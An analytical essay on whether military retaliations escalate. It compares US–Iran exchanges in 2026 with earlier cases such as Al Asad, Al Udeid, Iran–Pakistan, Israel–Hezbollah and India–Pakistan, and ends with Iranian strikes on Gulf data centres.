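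Other statisticians questioned whether Haushofer and colleagues' methods suited data whose statistical properties change over time. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher answered in *Reply to Golan et al* that they had already allowed for changes from year to year. On balance, the case that both sides retaliated is stronger because it rests on two separate corrections, but how strong the Palestinian response looks still depends on what one counts.

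None of these studies can show whether leaders acted to look forceful, because revenge, deterrence and an attempt to destroy the enemy's weapons could all produce the same pattern of dates and deaths. The Discover commentary *Israel and Palestine are Both Fighting Back...?* adds that day-to-day timing cannot settle who is to blame for a conflict. The comparison with Iran and the United States is also loose, because Israel was fighting armed groups in territory it partly controlled, and those groups had no single command to decide the size of a reply.

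### From one drone to a desalination plant

Iran and the United States attacked each other often enough after the ceasefire of April 2026 to allow a rough test of whether the rule holds between governments. On 17 June they signed a preliminary agreement to end the war. It called for a ceasefire, 60 days of negotiation and free passage through the Strait of Hormuz, the channel out of the Persian Gulf that carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas before the war. In return, the United States would lift its blockade of Iranian ports and let Iran sell oil. Iran read the agreement as giving it a right to manage shipping through the strait, while the US Navy was protecting a route near Oman that avoided Iranian control.

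Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026) reports that on 25 June an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship on the Omani route, causing no casualties or major damage. The next day American forces struck missile and drone sites and coastal radars in Iran. On 27 June Iran attacked a tanker, the United States struck again, and Iran fired on Kuwait and Bahrain, which both host American troops.

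The fighting then stopped for about a week. Both governments sent delegations to Qatar, but the delegations did not meet. In early July, during Khamenei's long funeral, Iran attacked three more ships. This time the United States hit air defences, radars and more than 60 small Revolutionary Guards boats, and cancelled the waiver that had allowed Iran to sell oil for dollars. By 10 July it had struck over 170 military targets, according to The Week's *Strait of Hormuz standoff* (2026). Iran expanded its targets to include Qatar, the mediator.

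In mid-July Washington restored the blockade and sent its aircraft further north, far from the strait. On 17 July it struck bridges and power stations in southern Iran and brought down a major port's tower, which Washington said the Guards used to watch ships. Iran attacked a desalination plant in Kuwait that day and again the next. An Iranian missile also hit troop quarters at an air base in Jordan on 17 July, killing three American soldiers (Institute for the Study of War, 2026). Iran said American strikes had killed at least 46 people since the fighting resumed.

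These three weeks appear to follow the growth rule. A drone that hurt nobody led to strikes on several military sites, then on more than 170, and then on power stations. At most steps, the American reply was clearly larger than the attack it answered. Trump stated the principle in July, warning that "if it happens again, it will get much worse!"

Iran's replies fit the rule less well. Its drones and missiles did far less damage than the American strikes that preceded them, so measured by sites hit, its k was well below 1. Iran did exceed its own previous replies, firing on two countries in June, three in early July and then on a base in a fourth, so its baseline seems to have been its own last effort, as in October 2024. Iran's leaders could still have felt that they were keeping up, because a few hits on bases and a water supply can frighten an ally of the United States more than the loss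 of 60 speedboats worries Tehran. But we can't measure that from the public record.

The wish to look forceful is only one explanation for the growth in American strikes. Washington wanted Iran to stop attacking ships, but Iran continued, and governments often try a heavier punishment when a lighter one fails. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said its strikes were meant to reduce Iran's ability to threaten shipping. Boats, radars and missile sites fit that purpose better than they fit a show of force, while the bridges and power stations look more like targets chosen to put pressure on Iran's economy. Trump's warning fits either explanation, since threatening worse to come is both a boast and a way to change an opponent's behaviour.

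### The pause, and the smaller exchanges after it

On 23 July Trump threatened to expand the strikes. Unnamed Iranian officials told *The New York Times* that on the same day Iran turned down an American ceasefire offer carried by Iraq's prime minister, whose office denied the report. American forces struck again on 24 July, hitting targets that included a Guards naval college on the Caspian coast, and then both sides stopped.

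NPR's *U.S. pauses attacks on Iran for a second straight day* reports that the reason for the pause was unclear and that the Pentagon did not answer questions about it. An Iranian army spokesman said Iran had held its fire because the United States had. An official involved in mediation said both governments wanted to return to the June deal, with Iran managing traffic through the strait under looser restrictions.

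The rule fits Iran's part in the lull. If a reply is k times the blow, a blow of zero calls for no reply, whatever k is. The rule fits the American part less well. Trump had just promised more, and Iran had killed three American soldiers a week earlier and was still claiming attacks on American bases. If he had been bound to exceed the last blow, he would have had to go on. Instead he stopped, and the lull lasted about a month.

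The agreement's 60 days ran out in mid-August with the two sides at an impasse (Abdalla, 2026, *Stalemate on the strait as deadline for US-Iran agreement expires*). Diplomacy was failing and Iranian commanders were hinting at a more aggressive posture, according to Al-Monitor's *How failing US-Iran diplomacy is giving way to fresh confrontation* (2026). But the next exchange began with a much smaller strike than those of July.

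On the last weekend of August, American forces hit rocket launchers on an island in the strait, which they said Iran planned to use to lay mines. *Iran fires on its Gulf neighbors, retaliating for US strikes* (Rising and Magdy, 2026) describes what followed. Iran fired missiles at American bases in Jordan, and defenders intercepted the missiles. On Tuesday 1 September, the United States struck air defences, radars and naval targets. By Iranian accounts, one strike hit a house during a wedding in the coastal town of Kuhestak, killing four people and wounding at least 68. Washington said it never targets civilians. Iran then fired on Kuwait and Bahrain, and a drone set fire to a residential complex in Kuwait's capital without hurting anyone.

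This exchange grew within a few days, as July's had. But President Pezeshkian offered that Tuesday to return to the June agreement if the United States did the same, according to Associated Press' *Iran says it’s ready to return to its ceasefire with the US* (2026). Both sides had hit harder in July, so the new exchange started at a lower level than the old one had reached. If each reply had to exceed the last one, with no reset between exchanges, the launchers on the island would have been far too small a target.

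Sascha Bruchmann, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in Bahrain, thought the Iranians had to respond by "reinserting insecurity and doubt" into the oil market after an American admiral announced a week earlier that the US Navy had secretly cleared the strait of mines and helped nearly 1,500 ships through. The price of oil did rise, from about $80 to about $95 a barrel. On this view, a few intercepted missiles could serve Iran's purpose as well as a large barrage, provided they worried traders and insurers.

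In October and November the two sides kept trading limited strikes. *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*, in the Russian business magazine Эксперт, relays an NBC report that the Trump administration deliberately avoided publicising them. If this second-hand account is right, it is among the strongest evidence against the claim that successive retaliations grow larger. A government that strikes to look forceful has no reason to keep quiet about it, unless the only audience it cares about is the enemy.

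The strikes exchanged on 17 November were roughly equal. The Guards said they had targeted an American radar at the Sheikh Isa base in Bahrain, and Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack. American jets then fired on one Guards launch site on the island of Qeshm. Abdallah, Choukeir and Stewart (2026), in *US, Iran exchange fire despite talks with mediators*, found no reports of casualties, and each side's officials denied any damage. The American account came from an anonymous official. Iran's foreign minister was in Oman the same day to discuss preventing military escalation.

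The table compares the four exchanges at their heaviest.

| Exchange in 2026 | Heaviest American strikes | Heaviest Iranian strikes | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June | Missile and drone sites, coastal radars | Two ships; Kuwait and Bahrain | No total published |
| July | Over 170 military targets by 10 July, then bridges and power stations | Three ships; Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Jordan; a desalination plant | At least 46 in Iran by 17 July, by Iran's count; 3 American soldiers |
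| Late August to early September | Launchers, air defences, radars and naval targets | Bases in Jordan; Kuwait and Bahrain | 18 in Iran, by Iran's count; 2 sailors on a ship in the strait |
| 17 November | One launch site | One radar, intercepted | None |

The exchanges grew from June to July and then became smaller twice. A rule with k fixed at 1.2 cannot produce that pattern. A rule in which k falls as the blows get heavier fits better, since July could have been the level at which both sides found the next step too damaging. But four exchanges are far too few to choose between rules, and the American elections in November gave Trump a separate reason to keep the war out of the news.

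The autumn figures may also make October and November look calmer than they were, if Washington kept its strikes quiet. In *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course*, a late-November column, Al-Sharif writes that Trump conceded Iran had launched more drones and missiles in the previous week than at any time in over a year. That cannot be literally true, because the year included the war's first weeks, when Iran fired thousands. Still, Iranian fire may have increased that month. If it did, the United States chose not to answer in proportion, which does not support the growth claim either.

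By early December the conflict was at a stalemate, with each side mainly trying to cut off the other's trade. Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement and would keep the blockade for as long as necessary. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, replied that Iran would "not remain in the same position", and a Guards naval official spoke of plans to break the blockade, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. Ships were still hitting mines, including two tankers in a single day, one carrying more than 2 million barrels of crude, according to a Guards statement cited in the Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

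Iran may yet escalate sharply to escape a damaging deadlock, a motive that the growth rule leaves out. Hamidreza Azizi, an Iran analyst at the International Crisis Group, warned in September that neither side could stay for ever between a truce and a full-scale war, and that one of them might escalate "in order to break this cycle". A large attack of that kind could follow weeks of small strikes or weeks without any, and its size would depend on what Iran thought it would take to end the blockade.

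### Like for like

ACLED's account of the war in March and April describes a different rule, in which Iran focused more on matching the kind of target than the amount of damage. Iranian strikes on energy sites in the Gulf peaked at the start of the war, after Israel hit refineries in Tehran on 7 March, and after it hit the South Pars gas field on 18 March. When Israel bombed steel plants in Iran, Iran attacked aluminium factories in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Iran also fired at a refinery, a petrochemical plant, a power station and the area around the Dimona nuclear site in Israel, which ACLED interprets as a response to Israeli strikes on similar facilities.

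Retaliating against the same type of target that the enemy hit has practical advantages for a weaker state. Iran could not destroy as much as the United States and Israel, but it could always answer an attack on a refinery by attacking a refinery. This kind of response is easy to explain to an audience at home, and it lets the enemy predict what it will lose if it takes the next step. In Schelling's terms, a type of target stands out as a stopping place in a way that an amount of damage does not.

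Threatening to retaliate in kind seems to have worked at least once. In late March Trump threatened to attack Iran's power plants unless it reopened the strait within two days. Iran promised symmetrical retaliation against the Gulf states, and ACLED says this pushed Washington towards negotiations. Iran did not have to threaten more than Trump had. The effect did not last, since American aircraft hit power stations in July, though by then the June agreement had collapsed.

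A reply can match in kind and still be larger. After Israel struck South Pars, affecting 12 percent of Iranian gas production, Iran hit the Ras Laffan gas complex in Qatar and knocked out roughly 17 percent of that country's energy exports. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show which strike was heavier, but they do show that a gas-for-gas reply leaves plenty of room for escalation. Iran also hit Qatar rather than Israel, although Qatar had not attacked it.

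Matching in kind can also spread a war to new types of target without either side trying to outdo the other. If Iran always copies the latest type of target, the exchange widens only when its opponent picks a new one. The July strikes partly fit this pattern. The Americans began striking bridges and power stations, and Iran attacked a desalination plant the same day, though it is unclear from published accounts which came first. A desalination plant is an imperfect match for a power station, and it was not a new type of target for Iran, which had hit a desalination and power plant in Kuwait in the week before the April ceasefire.

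Like-for-like retaliation describes Iran's strikes on industry better than the growth rule does. It explains little of the American bombing of radars, boats and bridges in response to attacks on ships, or of Iran's attacks on troops. In July Ali Abdollahi, the general who heads Iran's joint military headquarters, promised to capture and kill an American soldier for every Iranian killed, which would be exact matching, with k at 1. The Institute for the Study of War saw no attempt to carry this out, and Iran is known to have killed far fewer American soldiers that month than its own count of Iranian dead.

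Ghalibaf's threat in December followed the same logic as the aluminium factories. If Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, he said, nobody else would. Carrying that out would answer the blockade of Iran in kind, but it would do far more harm to the world economy than the blockade does.

### Replies, or a campaign

Both the growth rule and like-for-like matching assume that Iran was replying. The Institute for the Study of War disputed this in its 24 July update, arguing that Iran was presenting planned operations with their own aims as retaliation. The four aims it listed were to win international recognition of Iranian control over the strait, make the United States less able and willing to fight, restore deterrence, and split the Arab states from the United States and Israel.

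The institute's main evidence is Iran's choice of targets. Iran repeatedly aimed at the places where American troops slept and spent their free time, which the institute interprets as an effort to cause steady casualties until American voters demanded an end to the air strikes. The institute also took the reported rejection of the ceasefire offer as a sign that Iran thought it was winning. If the institute is right, Iran wanted a steady number of casualties rather than a growing one, and the size of each attack depended on its plans and its stock of missiles, so comparing an attack with the American strike of the day before is a mistake.

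The pause in late July fits this view poorly. Iran stopped firing when its enemy did, though a state in the middle of a successful campaign had little reason to. It may have expected to win control of the shipping through the mediators, in which case the pause served its plan. The institute's list also includes deterrence, which depends heavily on looking forceful, so the two explanations overlap more than they first appear to.

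The institute's argument works best for Iran's attacks on ships. The drone strike of 25 June was meant to enforce an earlier Iranian warning to avoid the Omani route, and it did not follow an American attack. Iran's strikes on the Gulf states and on American bases usually came within a day or so of American bombing, so "retaliation" describes them reasonably well, even if Iran chose the targets with a longer plan in mind.

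Washington's account of its July strikes deserves the same suspicion. It described them as a response to attacks on shipping, yet on 24 July its forces hit the barracks of an army brigade in Piranshahr, in the mountains of north-western Iran. The brigade specialises in mountain warfare and helicopter assault, and it is hard to see what it has to do with ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Bahrain and Kuwait struck Iran in secret after 11 July, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by the institute. Both countries had certainly been attacked, but by keeping their strikes secret they gave up any chance of being seen to retaliate.

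Researchers could test the institute's view as economists tested retaliation in the Second Intifada, by checking whether each side's attacks follow the other's or keep to their own timetable. The result would again depend on what they count. The answer about the Palestinians changed when rockets were counted as well as deaths. Iran appears to be reacting if only strikes on land are counted, but starting the exchanges if attacks on ships in the strait are included. Researchers would also need a reliable list of American strikes in October and November, which Washington has reportedly tried hard not to provide.

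## When have successive retaliations stopped growing?

Iran's exchanges with the United States shrank twice in 2026, for unclear reasons. Other cases ended more clearly. Iran and the United States stepped back from war in January 2020, as did Iran and Pakistan in January 2024, and an Iranian attack on an American base helped end the Twelve-Day War in June 2025. Israel and Hezbollah kept to unwritten rules for 17 years and then fought a war. India and Pakistan have ended each crisis since 2016 quickly, but each crisis began with a heavier Indian strike than the one before.

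### Al Asad, January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone near Baghdad airport killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran the Guards' operations abroad. Five days later Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Killing of Qasem Soleimani* (2020). Eleven hit Al Asad, which had no defences that could stop them, and each carried a warhead of 1,000 to 2,000 pounds (450 to 900 kilograms), Business Insider reports. They killed nobody, though doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 soldiers. President Trump wrote "All is well!" and neither government struck the other again.

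Warning probably saved many lives. Iran's plans reached the Iraqi government beforehand, as Tollast reports in *One year on*, and soldiers describe having time to evacuate in Task & Purpose's *US troops in Iraq had several hours of warning*. The United States and Iran also communicated privately through the Swiss embassy in Tehran. Within hours of killing Soleimani, the White House used the embassy to tell Iran not to escalate, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*. After its missiles landed, Iran used the embassy to say that its retaliation was over, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*.

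That message was useful because Iran's public statements conflicted. Foreign minister Mohammad Javad Zarif wrote that Iran had "concluded" its measures, while Khamenei suggested that military action was not enough. A former Swiss ambassador writing in Fortune (2026) credits such channels with preventing greater escalation, but he is not neutral about Swiss diplomacy and concedes that he can "only assume" what passed between the two governments that month.

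The exchange still led to a disaster that killed far more people than either side's strikes had. Hours after the missile attack, Iranian forces on alert for an American reply shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The operator mistook it for an American missile, according to CBS News' *Iran says U.S. bears blame for Iranian forces shooting down plane*.

### Iran and Pakistan, January 2024

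On 16 January 2024 Iran fired missiles and drones at what it called bases of Jaish al-Adl, an anti-Iranian insurgent group, in Pakistan's Baluchistan province. Pakistan said the attack killed two children. Less than two days later, according to USIP's *Making Sense of Iran-Pakistan Cross-Border Strikes*, Pakistan hit back across the border with missiles and fighter jets. At least nine people died. On 19 January, according to AFP's *Pakistan and Iran agree to 'de-escalate' after trading air strikes* (2024), the two governments agreed to stop.

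Pakistan's reply was larger than the attack it answered, so if successive retaliations grow, Iran should have hit back harder still. Iran could easily stop there, because both governments said they had aimed at insurgents and not at each other's forces, and Iranian officials said the dead on their side were foreigners. Both countries also face Baloch insurgencies. South China Morning Post's *Iran and Pakistan set to meet on Monday to repair ties* quotes a Pakistani official on their "joint interest in combating the menace" and reports that both governments declined China's offer to mediate. Turkey's foreign minister telephoned both sides, but by his account in The Express Tribune's *De-escalation imminent as friends engage in hectic diplomacy*, they told him they did not want to escalate, so he probably had little persuading to do.

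Soon after the settlement, gunmen killed nine people in Iran's Sistan-Baluchistan province, and Pakistan's ambassador identified the victims as Pakistanis. Al-Monitor (2024) reports that the two countries' foreign ministries went ahead with talks two days later.

### Al Udeid, June 2025

On 22 June 2025 American bombers dropped 14 bombs on the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The next day Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. According to NDTV, Iran's Supreme National Security Council said it had used as many missiles as the Americans had used bombs. That would make k exactly 1 by number of weapons, though Iran's count left out the cruise missiles. By weight, k is far lower, since each American bomb weighed about 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes). Trump said Iran fired 14 missiles,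 but Majed Al-Ansari, a Qatari foreign ministry spokesman, told Salem in an interview for *How Qatar defused Iran's attack on the largest US-run base* that there were 19.

The attack killed nobody. Most of the base's staff had left, and the defenders intercepted every missile but one. Trump had threatened to answer any retaliation with "force far greater" than the American raid, but he thanked Iran for its "early notice" and called the attack "very weak" (Axios, *No casualties reported after Iran missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar*, 2025). The Institute for the Study of War (2025) considered the attack "largely symbolic".

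The attack came close to bringing Qatar into the fighting, though Washington could dismiss it. Al-Ansari said Iran had given his government no direct warning, and that officials were discussing how to retaliate when Washington called about a ceasefire. Qatari negotiators then spoke to Tehran while the prime minister spoke to the American vice president, and the truce followed.

At both Al Asad and Al Udeid, Trump reacted before he knew the full damage. Nine days after the first attack, US Central Command's *Statement regarding treatment and ongoing service member screening for injuries* (Urban, 2020) mentioned only "several" soldiers treated for concussion. The Pentagon did not confirm until 11 July 2025 that a missile had hit Al Udeid. Satellite images suggest that it destroyed a dome housing a $15 million communications system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic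 Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June*. If leaders decide within hours, the damage visible on the first day matters more than the full damage. Trump may well have wanted to stop anyway, in which case the early reports mainly gave him an excuse.

### Israel and Hezbollah, 2006 to 2024

The 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah lasted 34 days and killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon and about 160 Israelis. Afterwards the two sides followed unwritten rules. Israel attacked Hezbollah mostly in Syria, and when it killed Hezbollah fighters, the group usually retaliated once, against soldiers near the border. In January 2015 an Israeli strike in Syria killed six Hezbollah members and an Iranian general. Ten days later Hezbollah fired anti-tank missiles at an Israeli convoy and killed two soldiers. Israel shelled southern Lebanon, killing a UN peacekeeper, and both sides stopped.

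In September 2019 the Israeli army went further to let an exchange end. Hezbollah fired anti-tank missiles at an army vehicle near the border and hurt nobody, but Israeli media reported that the army staged an evacuation of "wounded" soldiers so that Hezbollah would think it had injured some. Exaggerating the harm makes sense only if Israel expected Hezbollah to stop once it seemed to have got even.

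The rules failed after 8 October 2023, when Hezbollah opened fire in support of Hamas and said it would continue until the war in Gaza ended. For almost a year Israel and Hezbollah traded rockets, drones, shells and air strikes, mostly close to the border. In July 2024 a rocket killed 12 children and teenagers in Majdal Shams, in the Israeli-occupied Golan Heights, and Israel killed a senior Hezbollah commander in Beirut. In September Israel blew up thousands of Hezbollah's pagers, bombed targets across Lebanon and killed Nasrallah, and on 1 October it invaded the south. About 4,000 people had died in Lebanon by the time the United States and France brokered a ceasefire in late November.

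Under the old rules, an exchange could end because the provocation was a single event. Hezbollah could avenge a dead commander with one attack, but it could not settle its quarrel over Gaza that way. After Hamas's attack, Israel had also become much less willing to live with an armed enemy on its border. The violence rose slowly for 11 months and then jumped within two weeks, after Israel had decided to break Hezbollah's strength rather than respond to its latest attack.

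### India and Pakistan, 2016 to 2025

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and both claim Kashmir, which the Line of Control divides between them. Three times since 2016, militants have killed many people in the Indian-administered part, and India has blamed Pakistan and attacked across the line.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in Kashmir | Uri: 19 soldiers killed | Pulwama: 40 paramilitaries killed | Pahalgam: 26 civilians killed |
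| Days until India struck | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| India's weapons | Commandos on foot | Aircraft with guided bombs | Cruise missiles, glide bombs, drones, artillery |
| Deepest Indian strike | A few kilometres past the Line of Control | Balakot, about 50 km past it | Cities in Punjab, then an air base beside the capital |
| Pakistan's military reply | None acknowledged | Air strikes; one Indian jet shot down | Several jets probably shot down; drones and ballistic missiles |
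| Deaths after India struck | 2 soldiers, by Pakistan's count | None confirmed from either side's air strikes | Fewer than 200 |
| How it ended | Pakistan denied that troops had crossed | Pakistan returned a captured pilot | Ceasefire after American mediation |

India used more powerful weapons, struck deeper and hit more targets from one crisis to the next. The provocations did not grow in the same way, since the Pahalgam attack killed fewer people than the Pulwama attack, although its victims were civilians. India also took slightly longer to respond each time. Like Iran in October 2024, India exceeded its own previous retaliation.

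*Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, gives the fullest account of the 2025 crisis. On 7 May India hit nine sites that it linked to terrorism and avoided Pakistani military targets. Two of the sites were in Muridke and Bahawalpur, cities that observers had thought too sensitive to attack. Pakistan then appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. Clary argues that the crisis could have ended that day, since India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return, but Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that those losses were not enough.

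Over the next two nights Pakistan sent waves of drones, and India attacked air-defence radars in return, claiming to respond "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistan publicly denied sending the drones, so India's counterattack looked to Pakistanis like fresh aggression. As in the finger experiment, the two sides judged the same attacks differently, but here for political reasons. On the night of 9 May India attacked at least 11 sites, mostly air bases and radars, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. The two militaries agreed to a ceasefire the next afternoon.

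In Clary's timeline of the final hours, Pakistan seems to have accepted the idea of a ceasefire before it could have known what its missiles had hit. Having fired them may have been enough for Pakistan to agree to stop. Clary also gives much of the credit for the ceasefire to Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, who passed proposals between the two capitals, although India insists that it settled the matter directly with Pakistan.

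Prime Minister Narendra Modi said on 12 May 2025 that "Operation Sindoor", India's name for the strikes, "is India's policy against terrorism" and had set a "new normal" (Embassy of India in Helsinki, *English rendering of PM's Address to the Nation*, 2025). He promised a "fitting reply" to any terrorist attack and said India had only suspended its operations. The speech is close to an official statement of the normalisation claim, but it is a promise about future conduct. In November 2025 a car exploded near Delhi's Red Fort and killed more than a dozen people. The government called it terrorism, but India did not bomb Pakistan in the weeks that followed.

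### Five conditions

The next table compares seven exchanges on five conditions that might explain why some stopped. The death counts cover only the replies, with two exceptions. The count for Israel and Hezbollah doesn't separate attacks from replies, because it soon became impossible to tell them apart. The count for India and Pakistan also includes deaths from the Indian strikes.

| Exchange | Prior warning | Deaths | Original provocation repeated during the exchange | Mediator with influence over both sides | One side unable to continue | Outcome |
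|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Asad, 2020 | Hours, through Iraq | None at the bases | No | No; the Swiss carried messages | No | Stopped after one reply |
| Iran–Pakistan, 2024 | None | At least 9 | No | No; both declined China's offer | No | Stopped after one reply |
| Al Udeid, 2025 | Yes to Washington; Qatar denies any direct warning | None | No | Partly; the United States and Qatar together | Partly; Iran's barrages were shrinking | Stopped; war eight months later |
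| Israel–Hezbollah, 2023–24 | Varied | About 4,000 in Lebanon | Almost daily | No; Washington had little hold on Hezbollah | Hezbollah, by the end | Grew into war |
| India–Pakistan, 2016 | None | 2, by Pakistan's count | No | No | No | Stopped after one strike |
| India–Pakistan, 2019 | None | None confirmed from air strikes | No | Partly; the United States and Gulf states | No | Stopped within days |
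| India–Pakistan, 2025 | No formal notice, but Pakistan expected an attack | Fewer than 200 | No | Yes, the United States | No | Grew for four days, then stopped |

The war between Israel and Hezbollah differs from the other six exchanges only in that the provocation was repeated. This explanation could be circular, because an exchange in which one side keeps attacking has by definition not stopped. Repeated provocation explains something only if the attacks have a cause outside the exchange. Hezbollah's attacks did, because it tied them to the war in Gaza, which neither its rockets nor Israel's replies could end. In the other cases the cause was a single killing, raid or massacre, and a government could respond to it and then stop.

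The absence of deaths made it easier for Trump to stop in 2020 and 2025, but other exchanges ended even though people had died. Who died may matter as much as how many. Pakistan's strikes in Iran killed people Iran did not claim as its own, whereas the deaths of a dozen American soldiers at Al Asad would have put Trump under great pressure to respond. Advance warning seems to work mainly by preventing such deaths. It isn't necessary, since several exchanges stopped without it, and it helps only an attacker who is content to kill no one.

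Mediation does not distinguish the exchanges that stopped growing from those that did not, either. Iran and Pakistan stopped without a mediator, while months of American diplomacy failed to stop Hezbollah and Israel. Rubio probably shortened the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, but both governments had reasons to stop. An inability to continue explains the end of long wars better than the end of short exchanges. The United States could easily have bombed Iran in January 2020, and India could have kept fighting in May 2025. Weakness is a more plausible explanation for why Iran did not answer Israel's strike of October 2024. The halt in fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025 falls between these cases, and RUSI's *Why Israel and Iran had Decided to Avoid a Long War* attributes it to strategic concerns on both sides.

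A sixth condition, whether each government could say that it had responded, may matter more than several of these. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) discusses "face-saving narratives" as one of the ways that crisis wound down. In nearly every exchange that stopped, both sides had struck at least once. The exception is 2016, when Pakistan did not strike back but had denied that there was anything to answer. Iran's replies at Al Asad and Al Udeid were also much weaker than the American attacks that preceded them. Governments seem to need to answer an attack more than to exceed it, though Pakistan's decision to continue after shooting down Indian jets suggests that a purely defensive success may not count as an answer.

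### Growth within an exchange and between exchanges

Retaliations can shrink within each crisis even as successive crises grow larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side opens a crisis with an attack of size 10, the other replies with 5, and both stop. Some years later they do the same with 20 and 10, then with 40 and 20. Each reply is half the size of the attack it answers, so k is always 0.5, but the third crisis opens at four times the level of the first. India and Pakistan have loosely followed this pattern. Their first two crises barely grew after they began and the third grew for four days, but each opened at a higher level than the one before.

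During an exchange lasting days, leaders react to fresh damage and angry audiences, but in the years between exchanges they buy weapons, rewrite plans and judge whether the last strike achieved anything. Clary notes that in 2025 India and Pakistan used several weapons that neither had possessed in 2019. Two milder Indian responses had also failed to stop attacks in Kashmir. He expects later crises to be more severe, but thinks the losses in 2025 will encourage some caution for a while.

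Iran's retaliation against the United States did not grow between 2020 and 2025. Iran fired more than a dozen missiles after the United States killed one of its generals in Iraq, and about the same number after American bombs hit nuclear sites in Iran itself. In the nearly five and a half years between those two attacks, Iran fired no missiles at American bases, though Iran-backed groups continued to attack bases in Iraq after the first attack, on Al Asad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Conflict and Implications for U.S. Policy* (2020).

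The quiet after Al Udeid lasted only eight months, although the exchange had ended in much the same way, with an attack that came with advance warning, no deaths and a dismissive remark from Trump. On 2 March 2026, days into the new war, Qatar reported shooting down two Iranian aircraft and intercepting seven ballistic missiles and five drones, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. The way an exchange ends therefore doesn't reliably predict how long the peace will last. A mild reply may even shorten it, if it persuades the enemy that it can attack again without suffering much harm. No public record shows that American leaders reasoned this way before February 2026, but Iran had given them grounds to.

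### What the choice of cases hides

These cases were easy to find because they are well known, and exchanges that fade tend to attract less study. Clary's paper on four days in 2025 has more than 120 footnotes, while the clash between Iran and Pakistan is covered mainly in news reports and short commentaries. Exchanges that never began are even harder to count. International Crisis Group lists three occasions in 2019 and 2020 when the United States and Iran came close to war. In the first, in June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone and Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. That decision is known because Trump announced it, but most leaders who decide against a strike have no reason to say so.

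The same bias affects claims about trends. South Asian Voices (2025) argues from the crises of 2019 and 2025 that punitive strikes are becoming the norm and that each crisis is more violent than the last, but India struck in both of those crises. In June 2024, gunmen attacked a bus of Hindu pilgrims at Reasi, in Indian-administered Kashmir, killing nine people, and India did not strike Pakistan. A study of every major militant attack, rather than every Indian strike, would find a weaker link between provocation and retaliation.

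Seven exchanges also cannot show which condition causes an exchange to stop. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and seven exchanges cover at most seven of them. Only one of the seven grew into a war, so any condition found in just one exchange would have a one-in-seven chance of matching it by luck. The three crises between India and Pakistan are also not independent, since each government planned for the next crisis with the last one in mind.

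## What followed when data centres were struck in 2026?

The exchanges compared so far mostly involved targets that armed forces have attacked for generations, such as air bases, ships and refineries. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck commercial data centres in the Gulf, which NDTV describes as the first deliberate wartime attack on such facilities. Both claims can therefore be tested from the first time this threshold was crossed.

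A data centre is a warehouse full of computers that store data and run online services. Data centres that train or run AI systems are AI infrastructure, as are the power and network links they need. Most of the sites Iran hit belonged to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), or housed its equipment. AWS rents computing power to banks, companies, universities and government departments.

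### From the first drones to the April ceasefire

Iran struck before dawn on Sunday 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel began the war. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit its data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). Late on Monday it said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires did more damage. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, and it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at that site.

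Banking apps and other services failed across the region. AWS builds its network to survive the loss of a single building. Each AWS region groups its data centres into at least three "availability zones", placed far enough apart that one accident should not disable two of them. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing several data centres in one zone could leave too little capacity to handle the work.

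On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a building of the state-owned Bank Sepah in Tehran. The Jerusalem Post called it the bank's data centre. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) said the missile had destroyed the building. Iran's military command described it as a bank branch, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said it had been full of employees. The building may have been both, but each description suited those who gave it, since a computer centre that processes soldiers' pay is easier to defend as a target than a branch full of clerks.

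After that strike, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of possible targets that included offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in the Gulf and Israel, according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*. This is probably the list of 29 technology sites that CNN attributes to the Revolutionary Guards in Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). If so, it came ten days after the first strikes, so it could not have warned of them. On 31 March Iran made a second threat, naming American companies including Apple, Meta, Intel and Oracle and telling their employees to leave their workplaces.

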